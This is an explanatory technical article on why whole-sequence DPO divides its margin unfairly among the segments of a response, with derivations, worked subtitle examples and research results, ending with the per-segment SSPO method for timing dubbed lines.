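# Why whole-sequence DPO compares the parts of a response unfairly, and how per-segment methods respond

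## How DPO scores a complete response

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or a program marks one response in each pair as better, and training raises its probability relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. DPO replaces both steps with training on a single loss function. It performed well in its first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57%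 for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm.

A judge can reasonably compare short summaries as wholes. Other responses have parts that could be judged separately, such as the lines of a subtitle file, the steps of a proof or the turns of a dialogue, and later parts often depend on earlier ones. A single judgment of the whole response may then be a poor guide to which part the model should change, so several research groups have rewritten the DPO loss.

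### Segments and prefixes

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token response probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the response has a probability of 0.18.

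One can group the factors of this product in any way that keeps their order. Multiply together the factors for the first subtitle line, then those for the second, and the result is a product over lines. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

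where $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ its segments. A segment is a part of a response that a judge could assess separately. Its prefix is the prompt plus everything already written before it, so the prefix of the third line contains the first two lines exactly as the model worded them.

This equation is an identity. It holds even for a text divided at random, so it does not show that the segments are related. Segments are interdependent when the wording or quality of one depends on the segments before it.

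Subtitles show how later lines can depend on earlier ones. In one scene from the corpus that Cui and colleagues used, a lady sends her servant to buy incense "for the Grand Marshal". A later line reads "He can burn incense while working", with no full stop, and the next is "to calm his nerves." That last line is grammatical only because the line before it leaves the sentence unfinished, and readers need the earlier title to know who "he" and "his" refer to. If the translator had written "the General" at the start, a later "Grand Marshal" would seem to be a different man. In the Chinese original, the last line is a separate clause, so part of the dependence comes from the translator's choices.

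Register works in the same way. Russian has a formal and an informal "you", and the second line must use the same one as the first if the speaker is still talking to the same person. *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) gives an example in which a machine translation switches from one to the other between two sentences. In another example, "Julia" becomes Dzhuliya in one sentence and Yuliya in the next. Either version of the name is acceptable if the translation uses it consistently.

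To find out how common such faults are, they translated 2,000 pairs of consecutive English subtitles into Russian with a system that saw one sentence at a time. Annotators first judged each sentence by itself and then, if both passed, judged the two together. In 211 pairs, at least one sentence was bad by itself. In another 140 pairs, or 7% of the total, both sentences passed individually but were bad together. Checking each sentence separately would therefore have missed about two fifths of the faulty pairs. This count is, if anything, low, because annotators were told to fail a pair only when no other reading or additional context could make it acceptable.

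The 7% comes from a system that worked without context. Current models can read the surrounding lines, but they still have the same fault. *Discourse Dependency* (2026), a study of translation into Korean with large language models, reports that one character's name, Aquilo, was spelled three different ways, depending on the translation strategy and the segment. It also reports that verb endings shifted between formal and informal for no reason in the story, however much context the model received.

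### From a preference to a loss

The training data for DPO are preference pairs. Each pair holds two outputs for the same input, a preferred one, $y^w$, and a dispreferred one, $y^l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "loss"). To learn from such pairs one needs some assumption about how the judgments come about. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring the first response to the second is

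$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters. Add 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt, and all the predictions stay as they were.

The second ingredient is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. RLHF trains the model to maximize expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β penalizes the same divergence more heavily. Without the penalty, the model could drift into kinds of text where the reward is inaccurate, or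 settle on a handful of high-scoring answers.

This problem has a known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

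DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[ \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big].$$

The awkward constant depends on the prompt and on nothing else. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains consists entirely of probabilities that the two models can compute. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the ideal one, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the judge's actual choice, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

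$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\rho(y^w) - \rho(y^l)] \big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over the whole dataset. The quantity $\rho(y)$ is the log-ratio, the log of a text's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, which equals the difference of the two log-probabilities. It is positive if training has made the text more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The subtraction inside σ compares the log-ratios of the two responses. β now multiplies their difference to give the margin. The function σ turns the margin into a predicted probability that the judge chose $y^w$, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is close to one.

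Suppose the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the dispreferred one. The first is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the second is about 37% as likely. With β = 0.5, the margin is 0.5 × (2 − (−1)) = 1.5, the predicted probability is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 1.70. Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for summaries and 0.1 elsewhere. At 0.1, log-ratios of +2 and −1 would give a loss of 0.55.

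Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss as +2 and −1, because both pairs differ by 3. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the other response's log-ratio falls further. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show both log-ratios falling during training while the gap between them widens. They argue that a fall should be expected when the reference model has already trained on the preferred responses.

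The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model, is also worth a look:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[ \nabla_\theta\, \rho(y^w) - \nabla_\theta\, \rho(y^l) \big],$$

where $m$ is the margin. The reference model is frozen, so a log-ratio can change only if the trained model's probability does. The bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.18 in the worked example and 0.82 with the log-ratios swapped, so the pairs that the model has in the wrong order get the most attention. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder method without this weighting could wreck a model. Some of the summaries it produced consisted mostly of the word "when". But there is only one such factor for each pair. Every token of the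 preferred response carries the same multiplier, whether it is the word that won the comparison or a comma.

### The margin as a sum over segments

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Since a response's probability is a product over its segments, its log-ratio is a sum of log-ratios, one for each segment, and the margin splits up accordingly:

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i, \qquad m_i = \beta\,\big[ \rho(y^w_i \mid p^w_i) - \rho(y^l_i \mid p^l_i) \big].$$

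Here $p^w_i$ and $p^l_i$ are the prefixes of the $i$-th segment in the preferred and the dispreferred response, and $\rho(y_i \mid p_i)$ is the log-ratio of a segment, with both models' probabilities conditional on its prefix. The quantity $m_i$ is the segment margin, β times the difference between the preferred and the dispreferred log-ratio for one segment. The worked example might break down over three subtitle lines like this, again with β = 0.5:

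| Line | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, dispreferred | Segment margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Whole response | +2.0 | −1.0 | 1.50 |

Splitting the margin into segments doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the total. If the preferred log-ratios of the first two lines were +4.5 and −3.5, the segment margins would be 2.00, −1.25 and 0.75. They would still add up to 1.50 and the loss would still be 0.20, even though the preferred version of line 2 would be far less likely than it was under the reference model.

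Pairing segments this way assumes that both responses have the same number of them. Subtitles do, because each source line gets one translation. Two proofs of the same theorem may differ in length. We can still sum each proof's log-ratios separately, but not every step has an obvious counterpart in the other proof. If both responses open with the same line, that line's margin is exactly zero. After the responses diverge, the two log-ratios in each segment's margin are conditioned on different prefixes.

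### Credit assignment

A judge who prefers $y^w$ to $y^l$ says which response is better but not why. Credit assignment is the task of working out which parts of an output caused its overall score. If the judge preferred one set of subtitles because of line 2, training should ideally change how the model writes line 2 and leave the rest mostly unchanged.

A score for the whole response, $r(x, y)$, is a single number for everything the model wrote. One alternative is a local reward, which scores one segment by itself and ignores its effect on later segments. In *From Utterance to Vividity*, for instance, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model rate the vividness of single subtitle lines from 0 to 100. They call training on such scores process-supervised, and training on whole-response scores outcome-supervised. A low local reward identifies a weak line, but local rewards don't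 help with a fault like Dzhuliya and Yuliya, where each line deserves full marks by itself.

The other possibility is that whole-response training does some credit assignment on its own. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes DPO as rewarding the response as a whole and leaving the credit of single tokens implicit. This implicit credit can still be inspected after training. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens as well as over segments, so one can compute each token's share and see where it is high or low.

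Rafailov and colleagues did this in 2024 with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and planted two errors in it, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The log-ratios of the wrong words stood out, while those of the other words hardly changed, even though the model had been trained only on preferences between whole summaries. A likely explanation is that, over thousands of training pairs, the updates to words that appear equally often in winning and losing summaries roughly cancel, while the updates against a recurring kind of error accumulate. If so, the quality of the data limits the quality of the credit. Rafailov and colleagues likewise say that the training data determine how close the learned credit comes to the true reward.

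The evidence is thin, however, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge when they call for a large-scale study to follow their qualitative one. Their example is also easy, since the two summaries are identical except for the planted errors. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of models that write database queries, repeats the finding with the qualification "to some extent", but it cites the earlier work rather than confirming the finding independently.

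*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example on the other side. It compares DPO with a variant, DPO-BMC, on a prompt that asks for five numbers in descending order. The variant gave higher credit to the decisive words, such as "descending order", and penalised the wrong tokens in the losing answer, while plain DPO was less precise. This is again a single illustrated pair, from a paper that favours the variant. *Se-DPO* (2026), which proposes a method that learns token credit during training, gives a reason for caution about any example taken at one point in training. In one of its runs, the top fifth of tokens by credit early in training overlapped by only 33.6% with the top fifth at the end.

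## Why the segment terms do not compare like with like

Once two responses diverge, each segment margin compares texts that follow different prefixes. In an appendix to their dubbing paper, Cui and colleagues object to DPO because this comparison is not a fair "apples-to-apples" one. They add that a model can learn from a single judgment of the complete pair that one set of lines is better than the other, but not how to word line 2. They offer both points to explain why whole-response DPO hardly improved the timing of dubbed lines in their experiments.

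Their description of the mismatch is correct. It is less clear whether the mismatch does any harm, because the loss depends only on the total margin, and distortions in the segment margins might cancel. We can check this by working out what the segment margins would be in a perfectly trained model.

### Continuation value

Suppose the reward for a whole response is the sum of the rewards for its segments, $r_1 + \dots + r_n$. Each $r_i$ may depend on earlier segments, so a line can lose points for spelling a name differently from the line before. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model's probability for a whole response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

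The probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that begin with it. These responses have already earned the same reward and differ only in the reward still to come. That future reward enters the sum through a single quantity,

$$V(p) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\, e^{\text{future reward}/\beta} \,\big|\, p \,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over the continuations that the reference model would write after the prefix $p$. This is the continuation value, a measure of how well the rest of the response can be expected to score from there. It is never lower than the plain average of the future reward and never higher than the best that any continuation could earn. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove these bounds for an equivalent quantity, and show that a large β brings it close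 to the average and a small β close to the maximum. At the end of a response nothing remains to be earned, so $V$ is zero.

Write $R(p)$ for the reward earned so far. The best model then writes the prefix $p$ with probability

$$\pi^*(p \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)\, e^{[R(p) + V(p)]/\beta}.$$

Let $p_{i+1}$ be the prefix $p_i$ with segment $y_i$ added. Dividing the probability of $p_{i+1}$ by that of $p_i$ gives the probability of the segment. $Z(x)$ and all the earlier rewards cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

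$$\beta\, \rho^*(y_i \mid p_i) = r_i + V(p_{i+1}) - V(p_i),$$

where $\rho^*$ is the log-ratio under the best model. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive the same equation for single tokens. A segment's log-ratio is thus its own reward plus the change it makes to the prospects of the rest, all divided by β. A plain line can have a higher log-ratio than a witty one if it makes the next lines easier to translate.

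When this equation is summed over a whole response, the intermediate continuation values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is the total reward minus $V(x)$, the value of the prompt alone. $V(x)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels between the two responses as it did in the derivation of DPO. In the best model, the total margin is therefore exactly the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the dispreferred one, however early the two diverged.

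The margin of one segment is not so tidy:

$$m_i^* = \big[r_i^w - r_i^l\big] + \big[V(p_{i+1}^w) - V(p_{i+1}^l)\big] - \big[V(p_i^w) - V(p_i^l)\big].$$

The last bracket is the difference between the two responses' prospects before segment $i$ is written. Segment $i$ did not cause that difference, but the difference still counts towards the margin. If both versions follow the same prefix, the last bracket is zero. The middle bracket can still be nonzero, and it should stay in the comparison because a segment's effect on later segments is part of what makes it good or bad.

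### A two-line example

In this example, a response has two subtitle lines and β = 1. Line 1 is either A, with a reward of 1, or B, with a reward of 0, and the reference model writes each with probability 0.5. Line 2 is either short, with a reward of 1, or long, with a reward of 0. The reference model writes the short version with probability 0.2 after A and 0.8 after B, perhaps because A leaves half of its sentence for line 2 to finish.

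The preferred response, (A, short), has a total reward of 2, and the dispreferred response, (B, short), has a total of 1. Both have the same second line, which earns the same reward in each.

The continuation values after line 1 are

$$V(A) = \log(0.2e + 0.8) = 0.2954, \qquad V(B) = \log(0.8e + 0.2) = 0.8648.$$

The value of the prompt, $V(x)$, is 1.1031. We can now compute the log-ratios in the best model. For example, the log-ratio for A is 1 + 0.2954 − 1.1031 = 0.1923.

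| | Log-ratio in (A, short) | Log-ratio in (B, short) | Segment margin | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | +0.1923 | −0.2383 | 0.431 | 1 |
| Line 2 | +0.7046 | +0.1352 | 0.569 | 0 |
| Whole response | +0.8969 | −0.1031 | 1.000 | 1 |

The total margin is correct, but more than half of it comes from line 2, even though that line has the same text and the same reward in both responses. This happens because the reference model gives a short line a different probability after A than after B. The best model raises that probability from 20% to 40% after A and from 80% to 92% after B. The probability doubles after A but grows by a much smaller factor after B, where a short line was already the usual choice.

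Line 1 gets 0.431 instead of 1 because A, though better by 1, tends to lead to a long second line, which lowers the continuation value by 0.569. Both versions of line 1 follow the same prompt, so the comparison is like for like, and 0.431 correctly measures how much better it is to begin with A. The same 0.569 then appears as a surplus in line 2.

When the short and long lines follow the same prefix, the surplus disappears and the margin between them is 1, which equals their difference in reward. After A, the short line has a log-ratio of 0.7046 and the long line has −0.2954, so the margin is 0.7046 + 0.2954 = 1. After B, the log-ratios are 0.1352 and −0.8648, which give the same margin.

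With different numbers, a margin could have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. If the preferred version of the last line earns less reward than the dispreferred version, the line's margin will still be positive when the dispreferred prefix's continuation value exceeds the preferred prefix's by more than that difference in reward.

All these figures describe the model that DPO is meant to reach, which training could not improve. The odd division of the margin among segments is therefore not evidence that DPO steers the model wrongly, but it does mean that one should not read a segment's margin as a grade for the segment.

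### One weight for every segment

The other complaint, about the single judgment, concerns how training reaches that model. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ in the DPO gradient depends on the total margin $m$, so all the segments of a pair share it. Suppose three lines have margins of 4, −1 and 0. The total is 3, so all three lines get a weight of σ(−3), or 0.047. If each line had its own loss of the same form, the weights would be 0.018, 0.731 and 0.5.

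| Line | Segment margin | Weight in whole-sequence DPO | Weight with a separate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.047 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.500 |

The model leans towards the dispreferred version in line 2, but whole-sequence DPO gives that line only about a fifteenth of the weight that a separate loss would. Line 1 needs the least correction, yet it gets more weight than it would from a separate loss.

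Longer responses make this worse. Cui and colleagues have their model translate 35 lines at a time. If 34 of the lines each have a margin of 0.2 and the remaining line has a margin of −1, the total is 5.8 and the shared weight is 0.003. If each line had its own loss, the line with the negative margin would get a weight of 0.731, over 200 times as much.

A small weight is reasonable if the label is the only information available. With a total margin of 3, the model already assigns 95% probability to the judge's choice, so the label gives little reason to change it. The judge gave no opinion on line 2, and the preferred response may have won despite that line. If so, the margin of −1 is right and raising it would be a mistake.

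Whole-sequence DPO pushes all the segments of a response in the same direction, so it routinely reinforces worse segments and suppresses better ones. If the losing subtitles contain the better translation of line 2, training makes that translation less likely after its own prefix and makes the worse translation in the winning subtitles more likely.

How often does this happen? Take two randomly sampled sets of $n$ lines and assume that the differences in quality between matching lines are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The set with the higher total then has the better version of any given line with probability

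$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi} \arcsin \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where π is the ordinary 3.14. With three lines the figure is 70%. With 35 lines it is 55%, so the update to a given line goes the wrong way 45% of the time. Picking the best and the worst of many samples, instead of two at random, improves these odds but doesn't remove the problem. Real lines also depend on one another, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

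Giving each line of the original pairs its own judgment and its own loss can turn a harmless mismatch into a harmful one. The prefix terms cancel when only the sum of the margins enters the loss, but not when each line has a separate loss. In the two-line example, a judge who compares only the second lines of (A, short) and (B, short) finds them equal, so a separate loss would aim for a margin of 0. To reach that margin, training would have to multiply the probability of the short line by the same factor after A as after B. The best model uses a factor of 2.02 after A, but the same factor after B would turn 80% into 162%. No model can meet this target and also give the short line its proper lead over the long one after both prefixes.

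### What one pair leaves open

A 55% to 45% split is weak evidence about a line, but it points in the right direction, and a training set contains many pairs. Rafailov and colleagues argue for whole-sequence DPO based on what a model can learn from all the pairs together.

A single pair does not determine how the margin is divided between the two lines. To reach the correct margin of 1 between (A, short) and (B, short), a model can change only line 1, raising A from 50% to 73%. It can also leave line 1 unchanged and raise the short line after A from 20% to 54%. The loss is 0.31 in both cases, and for any combination of the two changes that gives the same margin.

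Adding more pairs narrows the range of models that fit. The example has only three free probabilities, those of A, of a short line after A and of a short line after B. If we add a comparison of (A, short) with (A, long) and another of (B, short) with (B, long), each with a correct margin of 1, only the model in the table fits all three comparisons. (B, short) usually loses to (A, short) but usually beats (B, long), so the updates that lower the probability of a short line after B can balance those that raise it. Each comparison also has to be repeated, because a Bradley–Terry judge picks a response with a lead of 1 only 73% of the time, and we can learn little about the size of the lead from a single verdict.

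Rafailov and colleagues prove a general version of this. DPO can represent the best model for any reward that is a sum over tokens, provided that both responses in a pair start from the same prompt and run to the end. The responses do not need to share a prefix beyond the prompt. The theorem covers what the loss can represent and where its ideal solution lies, but it does not guarantee that training on a given dataset will reach that solution.

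The proof also shows what kind of credit DPO can learn. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by $\Phi(p_{i+1}) - \Phi(p_i)$, where Φ can be any function of the prefix. These differences cancel over a whole response, as the continuation values do, so equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences between complete responses and the same best model. In the two-line example, one judge might grade the lines 1 or 0, while another might use the best model's log-ratios as grades, giving A 0.1923 and a short line after it 0.7046. Both judges would choose between complete responses with exactly the same probabilities.

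No number of whole-response comparisons can distinguish these judges, so DPO can learn to write the best response but can't recover the original grade of each line. It instead learns what reinforcement learning researchers call an advantage, which is how much better a segment is than the expected outcome from its own prefix. An advantage is a good guide to what to write next. It is misleading only when compared with an advantage from a different prefix, which is the comparison the segment margin makes.

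### How well DPO finds the faulty part

The summary with two planted errors, which Rafailov and colleagues use as evidence for token-level credit, also bears on the problem of prefixes. The wrong job title came after the false salary, so the model had to detect the title error on a prefix that already contained the salary error. It did so, and gave reasonable scores to the words in between. Rafailov and colleagues see this as a sign of "stitching", the ability to combine what was learned from different training examples to judge a new one.

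They also tried beam search, which keeps several promising partial summaries at each step. This should help if the model's probabilities indicate how good the finished text will be. Keeping five partial summaries raised the win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. The gain fits the theory, but a model could achieve it without assigning credit accurately to each word, because the win rate measures the quality of finished summaries.

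Yuan and colleagues extended the idea from DPO to other losses that use a log-ratio as the reward. They trained models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, using only labels for whole solutions, and then used the log-ratios to score single steps. To choose among several solutions to a new problem, they scored each solution by its lowest step score. Their method beat a version of Math-Shepherd while using less than 1/38 of the training data. Math-Shepherd labels each step by generating many continuations from it. Adding these step labels to their own training brought no further improvement.

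This is good evidence that whole-solution labels can produce useful scores, but weaker evidence that the scores find the right step, because the test measured whether they picked a correct solution, regardless of which step got the low score. Yuan and colleagues prove that the log-ratio of a partial solution equals a type of average over its possible endings, but the endings are scored by the model's own log-ratio. The equation therefore holds for any two language models, including badly trained ones, so it doesn't show that the scores find the right step either.

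Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, directly tested how well DPO locates errors. They argue that training on totals leaves local credit "weakly identified", since many ways of dividing a total among tokens fit the same label. Their alternative uses the same log-ratios but trains the score of every prefix to predict whether the finished solution will be correct. They compared it with DPO on finding the faulty steps in written solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical reasoning with known errors, and on picking the best of several complete solutions.

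| Base model | Finding faulty steps: DPO | Finding faulty steps: prefix training | Picking solutions: DPO | Picking solutions: prefix training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 39.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 31.9 | 38.3 | 19.9 | 20.7 |

The scores for finding faulty steps are F1 values, a combined measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, and those for picking solutions are percentages of correct answers. DPO nearly matches the alternative at ranking complete solutions but falls behind at finding the error. One would expect this pattern if whole-response training gets the total right but divides it poorly among the steps. A good result at picking solutions, like that of Yuan and colleagues, therefore doesn't show that the total is divided correctly.

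However, two features of the experiment make the gap hard to interpret. The models were trained on solutions in one format and then tested on finding errors in solutions in another, whereas the picking task used the familiar format. Gao and colleagues say this change may explain part of the weakness, with DPO learning layout habits that happen to go with correct answers. They also kept only one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, so the dataset contains few of the overlapping comparisons that could tie credit to a particular step. The gap fell from 11.3 points to 3.2 with the larger Qwen model, so a more capable model may need less help, although the two Llama models show no similar narrowing.

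The remaining evidence is smaller in scale. In the example of five descending numbers, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* describes DPO's token rewards as nearly uniform, although DPO gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens, such as a misplaced "13". *Se-DPO* reports that the overall ranking of tokens moved closer to its final order during training, although the top tokens kept changing. Together with the planted errors, these results suggest that DPO learns some local credit, and more for blatant and recurrent faults than for subtle ones. No one has yet measured how that credit improves as the number of overlapping pairs grows.

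### The price of one label

Theory gives some idea of how many responses it would take. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) conclude that, with good data coverage, learning from a total score takes at most a factor more data than learning from a score for every step, where the factor grows as a power of the number of steps. Good coverage means that if the model one hopes to learn would often take a certain action in a certain state, the training data include that action in that state often enough. All responses that pass through the state count towards this, whatever else they contain. Jia and colleagues extend the result to pairwise preferences and to DPO, where pooling responses in this way can exponentially reduce the amount of data needed.

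The saving is smaller than it sounds for language models, because in the token-by-token description the state is the entire prefix. A given prefix and last token belong to only one complete response, so covering every final state means covering every response, and pooling gains nothing. Pooling helps only where different texts can count as the same state. That may be roughly true of subtitles, if the quality of line 20 depends on the names and register chosen so far but not on the exact wording of the first 19 lines. Treating different texts as the same state also means relying on the network to generalise, in place of the coverage that the theorem requires.

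Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that replacing a score for each step with one score for the whole sequence adds a factor of $H$ to the error, where $H$ is the number of steps. No algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case. Their proof uses a problem with two actions per step and fully predictable consequences, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from combining many rewards into one number. They also prove an upper bound for pairwise preferences that grows with $H$ in the same way.

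The error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so offsetting a factor of $H$ in the error takes $H^2$ times as much data. If each of 35 subtitle lines counts as a step, that is 1,225 times as much. This worst-case rate ignores constants and can't predict how much data a real task would need, but it suggests why a few thousand pairs of long subtitle files might teach a model little about single lines.

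These results assume that a response's quality is the sum of the quality of its parts. This doesn't hold for a proof, because one false step ruins it. Ren and Xie show that if a response with $H$ steps succeeds only when every step does, a learner with whole-response labels may need a number of responses that grows like $2^H$. For example, if each step has two options and only one is right, a random attempt at 20 steps succeeds about once in a million tries, and the labels on the failures don't show which steps were wrong. Developers usually start from a model that is far better than random, which makes the problem less severe, but the label on a failed proof still doesn't show where the error is.

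The comparison is therefore unfair for the segment margins but not for their sum. Whole-sequence DPO compares two complete responses on equal terms, and with enough varied data it could in principle learn everything the model needs to know about each segment. But it rewards or penalizes each segment along with the rest of the response, and the resulting errors remain until other pairs correct them. When segments can be judged separately, as when a program measures the duration of each subtitle, reducing those judgments to one preference between responses discards most of the information. A per-segment loss can use the separate judgments, but its targets match the best model's margins only if both versions of the segment follow the same prefix and the judgment includes their effect on what comes next.

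## Dubbed lines matched to the length of the original speech

Dubbing is a good test for a per-segment loss because a program can objectively measure the timing of each line. Cui and colleagues' method, Segment Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), builds a preference pair for each line, with both versions following the same prefix, and gives each pair its own DPO loss. In their experiments, SSPO reduced timing errors considerably, while whole-sequence DPO hardly helped. However, the two methods differ in several ways, so it isn't obvious which difference matters.

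Speech in a dubbed film should last about as long as the original, so that it doesn't run on after the actor has stopped talking. This is hard when translating from Chinese, which conveys more per second than English, Thai or Spanish. In Cui and colleagues' corpus, a Chinese line takes 1.10 seconds to say on average, while its translation takes 1.31 seconds in English, 1.34 in Thai and 1.58 in Spanish. A speech synthesiser could speed up to fit, but then the speaking rate would jump from one line to the next. SSPO instead trains the translation model to produce wording of the right length.

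Each prompt contains 35 lines, with instructions and a glossary of names. The model copies out each Chinese line and writes the translation after it, which makes it less likely to skip a line or merge two. It first learns this format through supervised training, by imitating professional translations of 42 films and series from Youku, a Chinese video platform. It can't learn good timing from these translations, because the translators wrote them for viewers to read.

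### A penalty for bad timing

To time a line, Cui and colleagues have Microsoft Edge's text-to-speech service read the original and the translation aloud. They don't use the time stamps in the subtitle files, since translators usually copy those from the original. If the original lasts $S$ seconds and the translation $T$ seconds, the penalty is

$$P = e^{\max(0,\,T-S)} + \max(0,\,S-T) - 1.$$

A translation of exactly the right length has a penalty of 0. One that is $d$ seconds too short has a penalty of $d$, and one that is $d$ seconds too long has a penalty of $e^d - 1$. The penalty is larger for overlong lines because they may run past the time allotted to them. The gap grows with the error. At a tenth of a second, the penalty is 0.100 for a short line and 0.105 for a long one, and at a full second it is 1 for a short line and 1.72 for a long one.

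In the paper's example, the Chinese line lasts 2.89 seconds and has five candidate translations. The quality score comes from two models that rate a translation without comparing it to a human translation.

| Translation | Use | Seconds | Quality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History repeats, but we can't go back to what was. | not used | 2.66 | 85.6 | 0.23 |
| History might replay, but mankind cannot go back in time. | discarded | 2.73 | 84.2 | 0.16 |
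| Even if history repeats, the past remains forever inaccessible to us. | preferred | 2.93 | 89.3 | 0.04 |
| Although history may repeat itself, humans cannot return to the past. | not used | 3.03 | 91.4 | 0.15 |
| History often echoes, yet there's no way […] to turn back the clock. | dispreferred | 3.19 | 89.8 | 0.35 |

The preferred translation is 0.04 seconds too long, so its penalty is $e^{0.04} - 1$, or about 0.04. The dispreferred one is 0.30 seconds too long, so its penalty is $e^{0.30} - 1$, or about 0.35. SSPO uses quality only to filter the candidates. The fourth translation has the highest quality score, but SSPO doesn't use it because its timing is neither the best nor the worst.

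### One pair for every line

To build the training data, the supervised model samples 20 translations of line 1 at a temperature of 1.4, which makes unusual wordings more likely. The procedure removes duplicates and the worst fifth by quality, then takes the translation with the lowest penalty as preferred and the one with the highest penalty as dispreferred. Only the preferred translation joins the prefix, from which the model samples 20 translations of line 2, and the process repeats through line 35.

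Nearly all translations of some lines, such as "Good morning", have the same length, so a preference between two of them would teach the model nothing useful. SSPO therefore leaves a line out of training if it has fewer than four distinct translations or if the best and worst penalties differ by less than 0.08. Cui and colleagues trained on about 10,000 lines from roughly 600 prompts of 35 lines each. Those prompts contain about 21,000 lines, so the filter seems to have removed about half.

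The loss is a sum over the lines that remain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSPO}} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\rho(y_i^w \mid p_i) - \rho(y_i^l \mid p_i)] \big), \qquad p_i = (x, y_1^w, \dots, y_{i-1}^w).$$

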